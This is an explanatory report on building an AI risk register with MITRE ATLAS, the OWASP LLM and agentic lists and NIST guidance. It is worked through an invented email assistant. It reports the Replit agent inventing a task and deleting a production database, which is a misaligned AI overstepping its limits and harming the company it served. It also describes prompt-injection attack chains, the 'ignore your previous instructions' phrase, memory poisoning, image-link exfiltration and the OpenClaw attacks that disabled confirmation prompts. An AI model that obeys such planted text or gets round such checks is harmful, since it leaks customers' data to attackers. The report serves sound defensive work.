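# Using MITRE ATLAS, OWASP and NIST together in an AI risk register

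## What a risk register is and what MITRE, OWASP and NIST publish

An AI risk register is an organisation's list of what could go wrong with its AI systems. It records how likely each event is, how harmful it would be, who is responsible for it, and what the organisation is doing about it. Four publications can help fill it in. MITRE ATLAS catalogues techniques for attacking AI. The OWASP Top 10 lists rank security risks in applications. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes both a taxonomy of attacks on AI and the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to managing AI risk across an organisation. Each of the four describes the same threat differently because each has a different purpose.

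### The register and its columns

Risk registers are also used outside AI, and NIST's guidance on them comes from general cybersecurity. The NIST report *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (IR 8286r1; Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses the US Office of Management and Budget's definition of a risk register: "a repository of risk information including the data understood about risks over ...". People keep updating a register as they assess a risk, respond to it and reassess it.

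Quinn and colleagues want a register for every high-value system. The organisation then merges these registers, and its executives work from a short ranked extract, the risk profile. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft, applies the same arrangement to technology risk in general. Quinn and colleagues also warn against waiting for a finished register before fixing an obvious problem.

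Their template has twelve columns. The right-hand side of the table shows the first entry in their sample register, which is fictional.

| Column | What goes in it | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| ID | A number for referring to the entry | 1 |
| Priority | Its rank among the entries | 5 |
| Risk description | A short risk scenario | PC stolen from the reception area |
| Risk category | A theme for grouping entries | Physical and Environmental Protection |
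| Likelihood | Estimated probability before any further response | .75 |
| Impact | Estimated consequences without a further response | .1 |
| Exposure rating | Likelihood and impact combined | 7.5% (low) |
| Response type | Accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid | Accept |
| Response cost | Estimated cost of the response | $0 |
| Response description | What the organisation will do | None required |
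| Risk owner | The person accountable | Kira Caldwell |
| Status | Where the entry stands now | Open |

In the sample, the exposure rating is likelihood multiplied by impact, and risks are prioritized by that rating. Estimating the two inputs is harder than multiplying them. A ransomware attack that locks the financial systems has a likelihood of .9 and an impact of .9, which gives 81%, rounded in the sample to 80%. It ranks first, with $3.7 million set aside for segmenting the internal network and improving the backups.

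Organisations can add or drop columns. A sensible addition is residual risk, the risk that remains once the controls are in place, because the template shows only the assessment before the response. The reasoning and assumptions behind an entry can go in a separate risk detail record to keep the register short enough to read.

### Threat, technique, weakness, risk and control

Quinn and colleagues recommend that every risk description include a threat, an asset, a method and an impact. One example in their report, "PC stolen from the reception area", gives only an asset and an event. Their better example is a risk scenario, a sentence that names the cause, the event and the consequence for a particular system: construction work cuts an unprotected fibre-optic line, the data centre loses its connection, and the financial systems go down.

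In the stolen PC example, the threat is a thief. The technique is the thief's method, such as walking in with a parcel and posing as a courier. The weaknesses are that the PC is unattended and its disk is unencrypted. The risk is that the thief takes the PC and reads the customer files on it, which has some likelihood and would cause some harm. Encrypting the disk is a control, a measure that makes the risk less likely or less harmful. The company could still lose the hardware, and this remaining risk is called residual risk.

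Threats and weaknesses do not match one to one. The thief could come through a window instead, and the unencrypted disk would expose the same files if an employee left the machine on a train. Quinn and colleagues point out that a weakness does no harm until a threat acts on it. A threat with no matching weakness may also produce no risk. The figures depend on the particular machine, too. An impact of .1 is reasonable for a PC that holds nothing of value but much too low for one full of customer files.

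Quinn and colleagues use the word "vulnerability" where this report uses "weakness". They acknowledge that in their series of reports it sometimes means a specific flaw and sometimes a method of compromise, or technique. A register needs separate words for the two, or entries about what attackers do will get mixed up with entries about what is wrong with the system.

### Prompt injection

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An application built on such a model combines the developer's instructions with the material the model will work on, and sends both to the model as one stream of text.

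David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruitment tool. The developer's instruction is to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and the CV follows as data. A candidate adds hidden text to the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Nothing inside the model marks the first sentence as an order and the second as mere content, so the model may obey the candidate. This is prompt injection: input that makes a language model act against its developer's intentions. (MITRE, OWASP and NIST draw the boundary in different places.)

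In direct prompt injection, as the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre explains, the attacker types the hostile text into the chat. In indirect prompt injection, as with the CV, the attacker plants the text in something the model will read later, such as a web page, a document or an email, and needs no access to the system.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece to warn security staff against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database never runs the data. Language models have no such separation between instructions and data. Developers can make an attack harder by training a model to prioritise its instructions or by marking which text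 is data. Filtering out known phrases does little, because an attacker can reword the same request endlessly.

David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully cure prompt injection. This is a forecast, but it is a sensible basis for a register, because a company that plans for a cure has no other defence if the cure fails. On this view, prompt injection stays in the register as a residual risk, and no product can close the entry. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that a language model may be a poor choice for the task. The response type in the template would then be "avoid".

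### An invented email assistant

How much a prompt injection matters depends on what the model can do. The example from here on is an invented company that runs an email assistant built on a large language model. The assistant reads customers' emails, looks up account records to answer them, and can send replies. It is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools.

Suppose an outsider emails a question about an invoice, followed by a line telling the assistant to look up a different customer's record and include it in the reply. The outsider is the threat, and indirect prompt injection is the technique. The weakness is that the assistant can open any account while answering any email and can send the result without a check. The risk scenario is that an outsider's email causes the assistant to disclose a customer's account details, resulting in a data breach for the company.

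David C suggests sizing the impact by imagining that the attacker holds the tools directly. For this company, that means anyone with an email address could search the account records and send mail in the company's name. As a control, David C favours the idea that a model handling text from some party should have only that party's privileges, which came from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on the social network X. The assistant could then open only the sender's own account. An attacker who had taken over a customer's mailbox could still get at that customer's record, which leaves some residual risk.

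### Who publishes what

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, publishes ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). MITRE (2023) describes it as a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques drawn from real attacks and from demonstrations by red teams, who attack systems to test them. It is for security analysts and people who build or install AI. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, explain that AI needed its own catalogue because traditional models of cyberattack do not fully cover the routes that AI opens up.

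OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation best known for its ranked lists of security risks. Its LLM Top 10 covers applications built on large language models, and a companion list covers AI agents. Hundreds of specialists contributed to the new edition of the LLM list, published in August 2026. OWASP (2026) addresses that list to developers, software architects, security teams and security executives, who need to know which weaknesses in an application allow harm and which to deal with first.

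NIST's attack taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines the names of attacks and classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It is meant to give people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems a common language. A draft successor that NIST (2026) released in November concentrates on agents. The draft uses "super intelligence" where the 2025 edition uses "artificial intelligence", which can confuse readers who see the draft first.

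NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations of any size that design, develop, deploy or use AI, and a revision is under way. It has four functions. Govern covers policy and accountability, Map sets out a system's context, including its purpose and whom it could affect, and identifies its risks, Measure assesses those risks, and Manage deals with them. The framework covers much more than security, including fairness and privacy.

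None of the four is itself a register. ATLAS and the OWASP lists can help the invented company word a description or choose a response, but they cannot supply the likelihood of a breach through this assistant or the name of the person accountable for it. Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend how much risk to tolerate because, they say, the answer depends on the application. The AI RMF comes closest to a register, since the outcomes in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) include a documented likelihood and magnitude for each impact and a clear record of who does what, but the company still has to find the figures and the people.

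### Where an entry should start

One entry can draw on all four publications, but somebody has to decide whether to start from the attack, the weakness or the system's context. There are serious arguments for each, and the choice determines what counts as one row.

If the company starts from the attack, the row is "indirect prompt injection", and it covers everything an outsider could achieve by that means. This approach is realistic because the catalogue of attacks is based on what attackers or testers have done. But the catalogue is the same for every company, so it doesn't reflect what a particular company's assistant can access.

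A row that starts from the weakness would be "the assistant can open any account and send mail unchecked". It also covers mistakes the model makes with no attacker involved. The company can fix its own software but can't control what outsiders attempt. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM Top 10, similarly advises in OWASP's September announcement (2026) assuming that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and putting enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do.

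Starting from context gives the risk "a customer's account details reach a stranger", whatever the cause. NIST expects most users of the AI RMF to begin with Map once their governance is in place. That order makes sense here because the hostile email that causes a breach in this company would do far less damage if the assistant only drafted replies and an employee read them before they went out.

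Quinn and colleagues list assets, threats, vulnerabilities and consequences as the inputs to identifying a risk, and recommend working both down from the organisation's mission and up from particular threats and weaknesses. That is good advice for gathering material, but it doesn't settle which input a row in the register should be named after. The name matters because it tends to decide who owns the risk. A row named after an attack is likely to go to the security team, one named after a permission to the developers who granted it, and one named after a disclosure to whoever runs customer service.

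A shared definition makes rows in different registers comparable, though it doesn't add any rows itself. Suppose one department counts only hostile text in incoming mail as prompt injection, while another also counts users persuading a chatbot to break its rules. Both registers may be sound, but executives can't add the two totals.

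## Starting from the attack: techniques in MITRE ATLAS

A company that starts its register entry from the attack needs a standard name for what the attacker does, and ATLAS supplies one. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computers and networks, so a security analyst who can read ATT&CK can also read ATLAS.

### How ATLAS is organised

ATLAS sorts attacks by tactic and technique. A tactic is the adversary's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system or stealing data from it. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, and many techniques have sub-techniques. ATLAS also has mitigations (its word for controls) and case studies, each of which breaks one incident or demonstration down into techniques.

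| Object | Example | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | Exfiltration (AML.TA0010) | 16 |
| Technique | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) | about 101 |
| Sub-technique | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | about 70 |
| Mitigation | Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions | 35 |
| Case study | Control of an AI agent through a hostile web page (AML.CS0051) | 57 |

Most of these counts come from CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide to the May 2026 release. The number of mitigations comes from EC-Council, a training body, whose total of 170 "techniques" includes sub-techniques. The data file for the later July release (MITRE, 2026) has the same 16 tactics and the same modification date as the May release, so the other counts probably still hold.

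Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK. MITRE added the other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access covers how much access the attacker has to a model, from using a product built on it to knowing its internals. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a copy of the target model to practise on.

Every object has an identifier, and a register should cite it along with the name because MITRE sometimes changes names. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) records that "LLM Plugin Compromise" became "AI Agent Tool Invocation" in September 2025. Because MITRE updated the existing technique, the identifier AML.T0053 still refers to it.

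MITRE also publishes the whole catalogue as a data file that software can read. Each technique's record contains its identifier, a description, the dates it was created and last changed, the kinds of system it applies to and a label for how strong the evidence is. If ATT&CK has a matching technique, the record includes its ATT&CK identifier. A short script could compare the identifiers in a company's register with the newest file and flag any record that has changed since the last review. MITRE's *ATLAS Data* (2021) includes sample code for reading the file, but the code fits an older layout and would need changes to work with the 2026 releases.

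### Prompt injection as AML.T0051

ATLAS lists prompt injection as technique AML.T0051. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* defines it as an adversary crafting malicious prompts that make a large language model "act in unintended ways". The definition requires an adversary, so it excludes a customer who confuses the assistant by accident. MITRE treats the injection mainly as an initial foothold that lets the attacker get past defences or issue commands that need special privileges.

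The technique has three sub-techniques: direct (AML.T0051.000), indirect (AML.T0051.001) and triggered (AML.T0051.002). In the triggered form, a user's action or an event in the system sets off the prompt. MITRE added this form in September 2025, along with other techniques for attacking AI agents.

The invented company could make a case for any of these forms, since they can overlap. The attack looks direct because the outsider writes to the assistant and gets its answer. It also looks indirect because the assistant reads the email as material to process on the company's behalf. If incoming email starts the assistant automatically, the attack is arguably triggered as well. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct prompt injections, classes email bodies as a channel for the indirect form. The company should do the same and use AML.T0051.001, with a note in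 the risk detail record that incoming mail starts the assistant. Consistency across teams matters most, because otherwise a search of the register for one identifier will miss some entries.

### What the maturity labels mean

Since September 2025 each technique has also had a maturity label, which MITRE defines as the level of evidence behind the technique's use. There are three levels:

- **Feasible** requires that someone has shown the technique to work in research or an academic setting.
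- **Demonstrated** requires a red team exercise, or another demonstration, that succeeded against a realistic system with AI in it.
- **Realized** requires that a threat actor has used the technique in a real incident.

EchoLeak illustrates the difference between the upper two levels, Demonstrated and Realized. This attack could take data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email, without the user clicking on anything. Damianakis and Psounis list it among the working exploits that vendors have confirmed. That is strong evidence that an attack like the one on the invented company's assistant can succeed against a real product, and it meets the standard for Demonstrated. Classifying it as Realized would require evidence that a hostile party had used it on a victim.

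The labels reflect what people have documented, so reading them as low, medium and high likelihood is a mistake. The first technique in MITRE's data file, Search Open Technical Databases, is an example. It covers attackers who read published research to learn how a target uses AI. MITRE labels the technique Demonstrated, but labels its sub-technique for journals and conference papers only Feasible. Reading a journal is cheap and legal, and attackers probably do it far more often than anyone detects or reports.

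The same record shows that a sub-technique can have a weaker label than its parent, so a register should use the label of the exact sub-technique it cites. A Realized label needs only one incident against any company, so it doesn't distinguish between a technique that criminals used once in 2023 and one they use every day.

### The email attack as a chain

Prompt injection would harm the invented company only as part of a sequence of steps. The harm comes at the last step, and ATLAS has a technique for each one.

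| Step | What happens | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The outsider's email reaches the assistant | Initial Access | Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) |
| Injection | The assistant treats a line of the email as an instruction | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) |
| Tool use | The assistant calls its account lookup | Execution | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) |
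| Collection | The lookup returns another customer's record | Collection | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools (AML.T0085.001) |
| Data loss | The assistant's reply carries the record to the outsider | Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) |

These identifiers date from 2025 or earlier. MITRE now issues a release every month, according to Cunningham and Dotter, so the company should look up each one in the current data file before copying it into the register, and record which release it used.

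All five steps have to succeed for the outsider to get the record, so the company can stop the attack at any of them. One ATLAS mitigation, Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data, applies at the tool-use step. The company could block the assistant from opening other people's accounts while it is handling an outsider's email. Another, Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions, applies at the last step. An employee who reads the reply and notices a stranger's details in it can stop the breach even though the injection worked. Stopping the attack after the injection is useful because David C expects that nobody will ever close the injection step completely.

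The chain should be one entry in the register. Separate entries for the five techniques would count the same loss five times and might give it five owners. The scenario can stay in the description column, and the list of techniques can go in the risk detail record.

The labels on individual steps don't show that anyone has carried out the whole sequence. MITRE's February 2026 report on OpenClaw, for example, labels the delivery technique Demonstrated and exfiltration through an agent's tools Realized. A case study is better evidence for a sequence because it shows the steps working together against one system.

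### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that can act across a user's computer and accounts without continuous supervision. Users extend it with add-ons called skills. In early 2026 the security community reported a series of problems with it. MITRE (2026) investigated four, dated between 25 January and 3 February, and published the results on 9 February.

In the first case, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet. The researcher could read the stored credentials for connected applications and, by typing requests into the chat, gain full control of the agent's container. In the second, researchers demonstrated a poisoned skill, which they shared through a public registry. A prompt hidden in the skill could make the agent run the attacker's code. Flaws in an API made the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000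 downloads within an hour.

In the third case, a single click on a link let an attacker change the agent's settings, turn off the requests for user confirmation and run commands on the host machine. In the fourth, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer put an indirect prompt injection in a web page. The agent read the page and ran a script that added lasting instructions to its future prompts, which let the attacker keep sending it commands from a remote server.

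MITRE broke each case down into ATLAS techniques and combined the four in a single graph of attack paths. It reported seven techniques new to the catalogue. Common techniques across the investigations included direct and indirect prompt injection, AI agent tool invocation, and modification of the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, describes the result as "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". Defending against a technique that many attack paths share should block more of them than defending against a rare one.

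Two of these techniques, indirect prompt injection and tool invocation, are also in the email assistant's chain. Modifying the configuration is not, because the assistant can only read emails, look up accounts and send replies. The company has good reason to keep those limits, since MITRE's table lists the mitigation for that technique as "Still Under Investigation".

However, the evidence about what adversaries rely on is weaker than Sundar's wording suggests. Researchers, not criminals, found or demonstrated all four attacks. The cases span ten days and concern one product, whose design made some routes easier than others. People who study AI agents also look for prompt injection, so it would be common in their findings whatever criminals were doing. The investigation is good evidence that these techniques work together against a widely used agent, but weak evidence about which attacks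 are most likely.

### Testing and watching for a technique

The best reason to start from the attack is that the company can test the resulting entry. An entry that cites AML.T0051.001 and the rest of the chain describes behaviour that a red team can safely reproduce, whereas "Customer data may leak" doesn't tell a tester what to try. The team sets up a dummy customer account, sends the assistant emails with hidden instructions to disclose the account details, and counts how often it discloses them. After the developers add a control, the team can resend the same emails and compare the counts.

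Defenders can look for the same behaviour in the live system. The company could log every account lookup with the email that prompted it, and raise an alert whenever the account doesn't belong to the sender. The alert would work however the attacker phrased the email, because it depends on the tool-use step. According to CyberDefenders, most security teams lack auditing of prompts and tool calls, among other gaps in this area.

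MITRE is building tools for this kind of testing. In early 2023 it released add-ons that let Caldera, its program for simulating attacks, carry out ATLAS techniques. Cunningham and Dotter describe newer work on scripted attack scenarios. The first ones included prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The tester can choose which model to attack, so a company could repeat the test when its supplier changes the model.

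A shared catalogue also helps people notice risks. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) reports that without a common vocabulary, teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. The OpenClaw community's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* sets out how someone could attack the product. It combines ATLAS with diagrams of how data moves through the agent, its messaging channels and its marketplace for skills. The diagrams are necessary because ATLAS doesn't describe how a particular product fits together. The invented company would also need a diagram, which would show that the assistant's lookup tool can reach every account.

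A successful test has limits, though, because no red team can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible injections. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>250</sup> texts of 50 tokens. If the assistant resists 200 hostile emails, the company has learned only about those emails and others much like them. Damianakis and Psounis sort injections into six classes according to how the text subverts the model, and the company would learn more from a test that draws on all six than from 200 variations on "ignore your previous instructions".

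Ticking off techniques can mislead in the same way. A case study of ATT&CK by the MITRE centre where Sundar directs research found that high coverage of techniques can hide gaps in how well the defences work. A register that shows AML.T0051.001 as "tested" should therefore record what the testers sent, how many attempts succeeded and which model version they tested.

### What ATLAS leaves out

ATLAS doesn't score likelihood or impact. The chain for the email assistant would have the same five identifiers whether the stolen record held a delivery address or a medical history, and whether the company received one hostile email a year or a thousand a day. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) argues that ATLAS and the OWASP LLM Top 10 offer "only partial visibility" into threats, and that AI lacks scoring systems like those cybersecurity already has. Without scores, according to the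 paper, designers and engineers can't tell whether a chatbot that makes things up is more dangerous than a recommendation system that drifts.

The ATLAS case studies can't be used to estimate likelihood, because they are not a representative sample of attacks. An attack becomes a case study only if somebody notices it and is willing to report it. A researcher with a striking demonstration has much more reason to do that than a company that has lost a few customer records. Some of the cases were not hostile, such as one from 2020 in which Microsoft's red team attacked the company's own system for allocating cloud resources. Even with a complete list of incidents, the company keeping the register would also need to know how many comparable systems were in use over the same period and came to no harm.

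ATLAS has no scores. A natural defence is that it is designed as a threat catalogue, so it describes what attackers do rather than how exposed a particular company is.

This reply is right about the catalogue, but MITRE has not always kept to this position. Its OpenClaw report proposes using attack maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood". That is reasonable for deciding what to test first, because a technique that criminals have already used deserves attention before one that only academics have tried. But maturity does not work as a figure for the likelihood column, for the reason the journal example shows. The company can copy the identifiers, the release, the maturity labels and any relevant case study into its entry, but it needs other sources for its estimates of likelihood and impact.

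Nor does ATLAS cover the assistant's own mistakes, since no adversary is involved in them.

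## Starting from the weakness: the OWASP lists

The OWASP lists start from the application and describe the weaknesses that allow harm. Some of their entries cover an AI system's own mistakes, which ATLAS leaves out.

### The ten entries of the LLM Top 10

The 2026 edition ranks ten entries. The summaries below draw mainly on *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from Respan, which sells AI testing.

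| Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data reaches a place or person that nobody authorised |
| LLM03 Excessive Agency | The model has more tools, access or freedom to act than its task needs |
| LLM04 Supply Chain | A model, dataset or other outside component is harmful or isn't what the supplier described |
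| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Someone corrupts the model, or the data it learns from or looks up |
| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | Nothing caps the computing that requests use, so costs soar or the service slows down |
| LLM07 Misinformation | A person or program acts on output that is believable but wrong |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | Outsiders extract instructions or tool descriptions that users were never meant to see |
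| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | A search that finds text by similarity of meaning gives the model planted or off-limits material |
| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | Another program runs or displays the model's output without checking it |

A register should cite the identifier with its year, such as LLM03:2026, because the numbers change between editions.

OWASP provides an explanation, attack scenarios and mitigations for each entry. The entry on excessive agency, for example, names three causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. Respan illustrates them with a tool that only needs to read a mailbox but can also send mail, a read-only feature whose login can change and delete records, and a high-impact action taken without anyone confirming it. The mitigations follow from these causes, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest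 LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists giving the agent fewer tools, limiting what each tool can do and narrowing its permissions.

OWASP also cites published attacks. *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide by the training company HackerDNA, highlights one from the disclosure entry. In November 2023, prompts that repeated a token over and over made gpt-3.5-turbo output more than 10,000 memorised pieces of its training data, for about $200.

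The ten entries cover different kinds of thing. Excessive Agency and Improper Output Handling are weaknesses in the strict sense, meaning faults in how developers built the application. Prompt Injection is closer to a technique, while Sensitive Information Disclosure and Misinformation are bad outcomes. A single event can therefore fall under several entries.

### Prompt injection as LLM01

OWASP's definition of LLM01 covers input from legitimate users as well as attackers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A customer who accidentally confuses the assistant could therefore cause an event that fits LLM01 but not the ATLAS technique, which requires an adversary.

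The 2026 edition widened the entry to include instructions hidden in images and audio. If the email assistant can read attachments, a hostile instruction could sit inside a picture of an invoice, where a filter that scans the email's text would miss it. Instructions in text may also be invisible to a person. HackerDNA describes Unicode characters that don't show up on the screen but still reach the model.

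Persistent memory makes an injection last longer. Some assistants save notes for later sessions, and an instruction that gets into the notes can affect every session that reads them. Sotiropoulos's *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which text planted in its long-term memory could still influence its behaviour weeks later. Cisco researchers found a comparable flaw in the coding assistant Claude Code and named it MemoryTrap. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) explains that a routine developer workflow could turn into a persistent injection. The invented company's assistant keeps no notes between emails. If the developers add a file of customer preferences, deleting a hostile email may no longer be enough, because its instruction could survive in the file.

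The entry also covers agents, where a successful injection can lead to a real action, such as an account lookup.

HackerDNA reports that OWASP begins its advice on preventing prompt injection by admitting that no reliable method exists. Attackers can even manipulate a second model that checks the first. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that three years ago people thought careful developers could largely avoid prompt injection, as they can SQL injection. He now considers it unavoidable. David C's forecast was similar but less firm.

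Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the resulting advice: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Developers should build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model.

OWASP cites Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", which developers can check for before launch. An agent is at risk if it can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. The email assistant does all three. According to HackerDNA's guide, removing any one of these abilities blocks the high-impact attack route. The company can't remove untrusted content from a tool that answers customers' emails, but it could limit lookups to the sender's own account or let only employees send replies.

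Leaving the sending to employees would not prevent every leak, because some programs load images automatically when a draft is opened. The new edition covers this risk under Improper Output Handling. An injected instruction could make the assistant put an image link in its draft, with a customer's details in the web address. As soon as the employee opened the draft, the program would request the image and pass the details to the attacker's server. The company would also have to block remote images in drafts.

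The trifecta checks for the risk of data theft, so an agent that passes can still be unsafe in other ways. An assistant that can close accounts, for example, could do serious damage without sending any data out.

### Component or actor

In December 2025 OWASP published a companion list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) explain in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the project had already covered excessive agency but needed to go deeper into agent security. Wilson said at the launch that the LLM Top 10 would remain a core resource with regular updates (OWASP, 2025).

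The right-hand column below applies the agentic list to the current email assistant, which has no memory and does not work with other agents.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Text that the agent reads steers it towards someone else's aims | Applies: the hostile line in the email |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Applies: it looks up another customer's account |
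| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with more authority than it should have | Applies: its login opens every account |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside tool or component changes what the agent does | Applies if it relies on outside tools |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Doesn't apply: it can't run code |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False material in the agent's memory or working text affects later tasks | Applies mainly if it gains a memory |
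| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | Doesn't apply: it works alone |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One error spreads through connected agents | Doesn't apply: it works alone |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person trusts the agent too much and approves something harmful | Applies if employees approve replies |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose while appearing to work normally | Possible, but it has few tools to misuse |

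Sotiropoulos illustrates ASI01 with an attack much like the one on the invented company. An outsider emails an organisation and hides an instruction in the thread. An employee later asks Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the thread, and Copilot sends earlier emails and attachments to the outsider instead.

The 2026 edition of the LLM Top 10 sets a boundary between the two lists. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers a model that is a component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that has become an actor, meaning it can use tools, keep information between sessions and start events that affect other systems. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* turns the boundary into questions to ask about every system: can it call tools, does it keep anything between sessions, what can it write to, and what lies downstream? The email assistant calls an account lookup, keeps nothing between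 sessions and writes to customers' inboxes.

The LLM list applies either way, so the company only has to decide whether to add the agentic list. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* offers a sensible rule of thumb: the LLM list is enough for a system that only generates text, and both lists apply once it can call a tool, write to another system or hand work to another agent. The email assistant falls under both because it is a component of the company's customer service software and also acts by opening records and sending mail. Respan reports that OWASP recommends reading both lists because many real incidents fall on the boundary between them.

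The second list can change which controls the company chooses. If employees approve every reply, ASI09 applies, because the assistant writes the text that the employee relies on. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, a Copilot assistant reports that a supplier payment has passed the policy checks, and a finance employee approves the fraudulent payment. A draft that begins "account verified" could mislead a busy employee in the same way. The approval screen should show whether the record belongs to the sender, using a check that the assistant can't influence.

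### Why injection and agency need separate fields

Prompt injection gets the attacker's instruction into the model, and excessive agency determines how much damage follows, or, as HackerDNA puts it, whether the injection is "an inconvenience or an incident". The table shows what happens when the same hostile email succeeds against three versions of the assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Result of the injection |
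|---|---|
| Open any account and send replies unchecked | The outsider receives another customer's record |
| Open any account, but an employee sends the reply | The outsider receives the record if the employee misses the problem |
| Open only the sender's account and send replies unchecked | The lookup fails and the outsider receives a useless reply |

A register with a single field, "prompt injection: high", would look the same for all three.

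The two fields also need different evidence. The evidence for prompt injection is the red team's count of successful attacks, which may change whenever the supplier updates the model. For excessive agency, a developer checks the assistant's permissions, and the finding stays valid until someone changes them.

In this company's entry, the injection field would say that hostile text can arrive in any incoming email (LLM01:2026) and that no complete fix exists. The agency field (LLM03:2026) would cover all three causes:

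- **Functionality:** the lookup returns a customer's whole record when most questions concern one invoice.
- **Permissions:** the assistant can open every account.
- **Autonomy:** nobody checks a reply before it goes out.

Both fields belong in the same entry because they describe the same loss, but they don't correspond neatly to the likelihood and impact columns. Limiting the lookup to the sender's account reduces the harm from a successful injection and also makes a leak of someone else's record much less likely.

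### The case for starting from the weakness

Developers can fix a weakness without knowing who might exploit it. If the lookup tool opens only the sender's account, it doesn't matter who sent the hostile email or how cleverly they worded it. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, told ReversingLabs that permissions can be deterministic even though the model is probabilistic. An attacker may fool the model after a thousand attempts, but the permission check will still block the lookup.

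The check has to be in ordinary program code. Respan's guide recommends checking each privileged request against a fixed set of rules before it runs. Instructing the assistant never to open other people's accounts is much weaker, because a prompt injection can override that instruction.

The same fix works when there is no attacker. If two customers have the same name, the assistant might answer an honest question by opening the wrong account, and the permission check would stop that too. Sotiropoulos describes a more serious accident at Replit, a company whose AI agent writes software. The agent invented a maintenance task and ran a command that deleted a production database. It could not have done this without permission to delete the database, whatever went wrong inside the model.

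Weaknesses of this kind are also easier to find than successful attacks. HackerDNA points out that a feature that should only read data but has write access is a finding before the tester sends any prompts. As controls, Mend.io lists limited permissions, short-lived credentials, spending limits and human approval for anything irreversible, and says security teams have had such tools for twenty years. The agentic list adds a principle of "least agency", which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* explains as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks.

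Among the ten entries, this argument applies better to excessive permissions, which developers can correct right away, than to prompt injection (LLM01), which they can't correct at all. It therefore supports starting with the parts of the application around the model.

Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that even this is partly mistaken. He argues that restricting an AI system's agency limits its ability to find and repair its own security gaps. He also expects security staff to respond to OWASP's advice by adding ever more approval steps, although nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance when the agent generates it afresh each time. He thinks it is better to detect failures quickly and let the system adapt.

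The first point hardly applies to an assistant that answers questions about invoices and doesn't need to repair itself. The warning about approval steps is fairer, since an employee who approves hundreds of replies a day will probably stop reading them closely. But a limit on which accounts the assistant can open doesn't require anyone to predict or approve its behaviour. The company can set that limit and still log every refused lookup, which would give it the feedback Maccherone wants.

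### Why ten headings don't make a register

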